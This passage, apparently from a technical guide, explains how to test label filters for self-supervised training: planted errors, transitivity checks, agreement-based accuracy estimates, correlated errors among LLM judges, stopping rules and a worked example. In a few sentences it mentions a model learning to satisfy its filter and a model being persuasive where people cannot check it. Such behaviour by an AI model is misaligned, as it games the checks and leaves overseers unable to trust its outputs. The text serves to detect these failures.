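The two prompts for the smaller model gave the same coverage but very different error rates. On these questions, the larger model was more repetitive than the smaller one but no more accurate. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but Zhang and colleagues found that newer models also repeat their mistakes.

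### Looking for a common cause

The developer should then sort the errors in the kept sample by cause, because errors with a common cause add up in training. Reading the errors can suggest a cause, but the developer should check it by comparing them with the correct labels. If 12 of 20 errors involve unit conversions and only 15% of the correct labels do, the filter probably tends to miss conversion errors. If half of the correct labels also involve conversions, 12 of 20 is not evidence of that problem.

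Twenty errors can reveal only the most common causes. A cause behind one error in ten would account for about two of them, too few to notice. A developer who tries twenty possible causes will probably find one that looks important by chance, and so needs to confirm any suspected pattern on new errors.

A developer can find more errors with the same number of gold labels by checking where the model's labels are least reliable. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) describes how to find these places without gold labels, by grouping the data separately and comparing the groups with the model's labels. In one group of 206 items, the method gave the model's labels for one class a trust score of only 0.20. The gold labels confirmed that the group mixed 109 items of that class with 56 of another. Such errors help the developer identify causes, but the estimate of kept accuracy can't include them because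 it requires a random sample.

### Planting known errors

Another test is to add wrong labels on purpose and count how many pass the filter. For preferences, this requires no gold labels, because the developer can damage a copy of a reply, for instance by changing a figure or deleting a step, and label the damaged copy as the better one.

One set of planted errors should be random, and another should follow a rule, such as always making the damaged copy longer. If 10 of 100 random errors pass the filter and 40 of 100 errors with longer damaged copies do, the filter is letting through labels biased toward length.

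Randomly planted errors can make a filter look better than it is. Suppose a filter keeps a True/False verdict only if a fresh attempt gives the same verdict. The fresh attempt is wrong on 20% of examples and repeats 70% of the model's earlier mistakes. The filter then passes 20% of randomly planted errors but 70% of the model's own errors. The developer should therefore also plant wrong answers that the model often gives, as Rahman and colleagues did when they tested how much harm wrong labels do in training.

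With a joint search such as ICM, the proportion of planted errors also affects the test. If only 1% of the labels follow the planted rule, the model may see too few examples to learn it, but at 20% the rule could influence the rest of the labels. The developer should try several proportions, and must remove all the planted examples before training.

### Holding back a constraint

Labels that pass a filter will rarely violate a constraint the filter enforces, so a low violation count is not evidence of accuracy. The developer can instead leave one constraint out of the filter and use it only for testing. Transitivity is a good choice for preference labels, since it involves three comparisons at a time and most filters don't use it.

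Suppose each comparison among three replies is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. The labels form a cycle either when only the comparison between the best and worst replies is wrong, or when the other two are both wrong:

share of cycles = *e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*)

If the correct preferences are transitive, every cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) contains at least one wrong label. Independent errors at a rate of 10% would produce cycles in 9% of triples, and random guessing would produce them in 25%. A high count is therefore good evidence that many labels are wrong. A low count is only weak evidence that the labels are right, because a model that always prefers the longer reply never produces a cycle.

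The formula is more useful together with a gold sample. If the gold sample gives an error rate of 10% but only 2% of triples contain a cycle, the errors are probably related.

### Repeating the run

The developer should rerun the whole procedure with new random seeds and, if it starts from initial labels, with different initial labels. ICM has collapsed on some datasets, and a single good run may have been lucky. If two runs give different True/False labels to 30% of the examples, at least one run is wrong on at least 15% of them, because exactly one of the two labels is wrong wherever the runs disagree.

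The worst run matters more than the average, unless the developer can recognise a bad run without gold labels. If the developer chooses the run that scores highest on gold labels, its score will be biased upward. For example, if five runs are all 80% accurate and the developer checks each on a separate sample of 100 labels, the highest score will be about 85% on average. The developer needs new gold labels to get an unbiased estimate of the chosen run's accuracy.

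### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement between labellers can sometimes reveal their accuracy without any gold labels. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the fact that two labellers choosing between two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂ and they are both wrong on a share *e*₁₂ of examples, then

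agreement = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁₂

If their errors are independent, *e*₁₂ equals *e*₁*e*₂, and the equation becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂)

Three labellers give three such equations with three unknowns. If each pair agrees on 82% of examples, the left side is 0.64, so each factor on the right is 0.8 and each labeller is wrong 10% of the time. The equations also work when some labellers are better than others. For example, pairwise agreement of 86%, 77% and 74% gives error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The developer has to assume that the labellers do better than chance, because three labellers who are wrong 90% of the time agree just as often as three who are wrong 10% of the time.

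The method fails when labellers make the same mistakes. If three labellers share every error, they agree on everything, and the equations give an error rate of zero even if 30% of the labels are wrong. Partial overlap also makes the estimate too low. Suppose each labeller is wrong on 20% of examples and each pair is wrong together on 10%. Each pair then agrees on 80% of examples, and the estimated error rate is 11%, little more than half the true rate.

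Platanios and colleagues tested their method on classifiers from NELL, a web-reading system, that decided whether a phrase named something in a given category, such as rivers or foods. The classifiers used different evidence, such as spelling or nearby verbs, but their errors were far from independent. On average, the rate at which two classifiers were both wrong differed from the rate expected if errors were independent by about eight times the expected rate. For two classifiers that are each wrong 5% of the time, that could mean both are wrong on 2.3% of examples instead of 0.25%. Some estimates that assumed independence were impossible.

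Their improved method drops the assumption and selects the error rates closest to independence among all those that fit the observed agreement. With four NELL classifiers, its estimates were off by half a percentage point on average. On a brain-scan task, they were off by 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four. But for three labellers that share every error, this method would also give an error rate of zero. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) explains that the problem is difficult because the correlation between errors is unknown, as well as the error rates themselves. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), a later paper with the same main title, adds logical constraints between categories, which can expose some errors that agreement hides.

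It is safer to use the same data only to look for proof of failure. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) checks whether any possible answer key would give all the judges a required accuracy. If none would, at least one judge falls short, although the test can't identify which. The test requires no assumption about how the judges' errors are related. But logical consistency "can never detect that classifiers agreeing in their answers are incorrect", as *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) acknowledges.

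### Models that make the same mistakes

Asking a model from another company may not give independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

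Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this and for each model's error rate, and the 38 models they tested still tended to share errors more than expected. The agreement equations fail whether the overlap comes from the questions or the training, so the cause hardly matters for testing a filter.

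The overlap also limits how useful a second model is as a judge. Suppose the labels are 70% accurate, the judge is 90% accurate, and the labels repeat all the judge's mistakes. The judge then agrees with 80% of the labels, which makes them look 10 points better than they are. Kim and colleagues found that judges tended to overrate less accurate models in this way and to underrate more accurate ones.

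*Maya a1* (2026) includes a check of this kind. Models from the Qwen family wrote and filtered the labels, and a Gemma model then relabelled 224 test items without seeing the originals. The two sets of labels agreed on 97.3% of the items. For each of the six disagreements, at least one label must be wrong. The labels for the other 218 items may all be correct, or some may be wrong in both sets.

Voting among many models has the same limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the wrong models usually chose the same wrong option, so the vote couldn't pick out the correct answer. Voting works better on easier tasks. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) reports that a vote of eleven models came close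 to human labels in several text-sorting tasks, though it didn't always beat the best model.

Tieman and Markou offer a way to choose a second labeller without gold labels. They compress two models' answers to the same open-ended prompts, separately and together. If the combined file is hardly larger than one of the separate files, the answers share much of their structure. After a correction for character frequency, the most different pairs had about half as much excess overlap in their errors as the most similar pairs. Comparing only the meaning of the answers didn't help. The relationship is weak (a rank correlation of −0.22), and even the most different pairs shared errors more often than expected. The method can help a developer choose between candidates, but it can't replace a gold sample.

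### What to log and when to stop

A filter that passes these tests can still get worse during training, as the model learns to satisfy it. The developer should record at least the following at regular intervals:

| Measure | How to record it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Majority share | Share of samples that give the most common answer, averaged over questions | Close to 100% while gold accuracy is flat |
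| Variety | Number of different answers per question, and the most common final answer across all questions | The same answer to unrelated questions |
| Response length | Median, shortest tenth and longest tenth | A sudden change in any of them |
| Label accuracy | Share of correct labels on a fixed gold set | A fall that lasts |
| Coverage | Share of labels that pass the filter | A rise without a rise in label accuracy |

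Coverage matters when the filter uses a fixed confidence threshold. Yang, Xia and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's confidence rose over about the first 100 steps of training on competition problems. A threshold that rejected a third of the labels at the start might later reject almost none, even if the labels were no more accurate.

The developer should use the same gold questions at every check. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, the model's labels change from right to wrong on 30 and from wrong to right on 14. Accuracy falls by 16 questions, or 8 points. The standard error of this change is roughly √(30 + 14) / 200, or 3.3 points, so the fall is 2.4 standard errors. With two separate samples of 200, the standard error would be about 4.3 points at 75% accuracy, so the same fall would be less convincing.

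A workable rule is to check accuracy every 50 steps and compare each result with the one from 200 steps earlier. If accuracy has fallen by more than two standard errors at two checks in a row, the developer stops and goes back to the last checkpoint before the fall. Waiting for the second check reduces the risk of stopping on a false alarm. If each of 20 checks had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one could be as high as 40%. The developer should also stop immediately if the model starts giving the same final answer to unrelated questions, and should set a maximum number of steps in advance.

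Training to the end and keeping the checkpoint with the highest gold accuracy brings supervision back in, because the gold labels are then used to choose the model. In the ICM run that collapsed on Alpaca, for example, picking the peak with gold labels would have made a failed run look successful. The measured accuracy of the chosen checkpoint is also too high. If 20 checkpoints were all 70% accurate and their sampling errors on 200 gold labels were independent, the highest measured accuracy would be about 76% on average. Neighbouring checkpoints make similar mistakes, so the real bias is usually smaller.

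The stopping rule above also uses gold labels, though less freely. This is fine if the aim is simply a good model, but the developer should then compare the result with other uses of the same 200 labels, such as putting them in the prompt as examples. Anyone claiming that a method works without gold labels has to choose the stopping point another way, such as by setting the number of steps on a different dataset.

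### Testing on stand-in tasks

Sometimes no gold labels are possible, for instance when the model judges work that no person can check. The developer can then test the whole procedure on a stand-in task with known answers and similar difficulties. If the real task is to find rare sabotage in long logs, the stand-in should also have long logs, few bad cases and misleading features such as an unusual writing style. A balanced set of school maths problems would be a poor stand-in. A good starting point is the datasets that Canavan and colleagues built, with prominent distractions, uneven labels and questions without answers.

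The developer should settle every choice, including the prompt, the threshold and the number of steps, before looking at the stand-in's answers. Gold labels can easily influence these choices. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* used known answers to choose which layer of the model to probe and which direction of each unsupervised probe meant True. This gave the unsupervised methods a small advantage they wouldn't have on a task without known answers, and they still did badly.

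If a filter fails on a reasonable stand-in for the real task, that is good grounds for rejecting it, but a success is much weaker evidence that it works. Even if the stand-ins were a random sample of possible tasks, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. In fact the developer chooses them, and can include only difficulties that someone has thought of. The stand-ins also differ from the real task in having answers that people can check. This difference may matter, because a model may have learned to be accurate where people could correct it and merely persuasive elsewhere.

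### A worked decision

In this invented example, a developer has 20,000 self-generated preferences between replies, and the filter keeps a pair only if the model chooses the same reply in both orders. The developer can collect 600 gold labels and sets three conditions in advance. The lower end of the margin of error for the accuracy of the kept pairs must be at least 80%, no single cause may account for more than half of the errors, and no more than 15% of either set of planted errors may pass the filter.

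The filter keeps 14,000 pairs, and the checks give these results:

| Check | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 200 kept labels | 176 correct (88%, ±4.5 points) | The condition is a lower end of at least 80% |
| 100 rejected labels | 55 correct | About 3,300 correct labels lost |
| 24 errors in the kept sample | 20 favour the longer reply | 57% of the correct labels do |
| 100 damaged replies | 7 pass | The limit is 15 |
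| 100 damaged and lengthened replies | 38 pass | The limit is 15 |
| 300 triples of kept labels | 9 cycles | Unrelated errors at 12% would give about 32 |
| Second run with a new seed | Same label on 96% of kept pairs | Unrelated errors at 12% would give 79% |

The filter meets the accuracy condition but fails the other two, so the developer rejects it. With a measured error rate of 12%, the few cycles and the close agreement between runs suggest that the model is repeating the same kind of mistake rather than that its labels are reliable.

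Because the wrong labels tend to favour longer replies, the developer adds a rule that the two replies must differ in length by less than a fifth. This leaves 5,200 pairs. The first gold sample influenced the new rule, so the developer draws a new gold sample of 100 kept labels, of which 92 are correct (±5.3 points). Four of the eight wrong labels favour the longer reply. Lengthened replies can no longer pass, so the developer plants 100 damaged replies written in a more confident tone, and 11 pass. Of another 100 ordinary damaged replies, 6 pass.

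The revised filter meets all three conditions. Eight errors are too few to rule out a smaller pattern, so the developer accepts the filter for one training run and uses the remaining 200 gold labels to decide when to stop.
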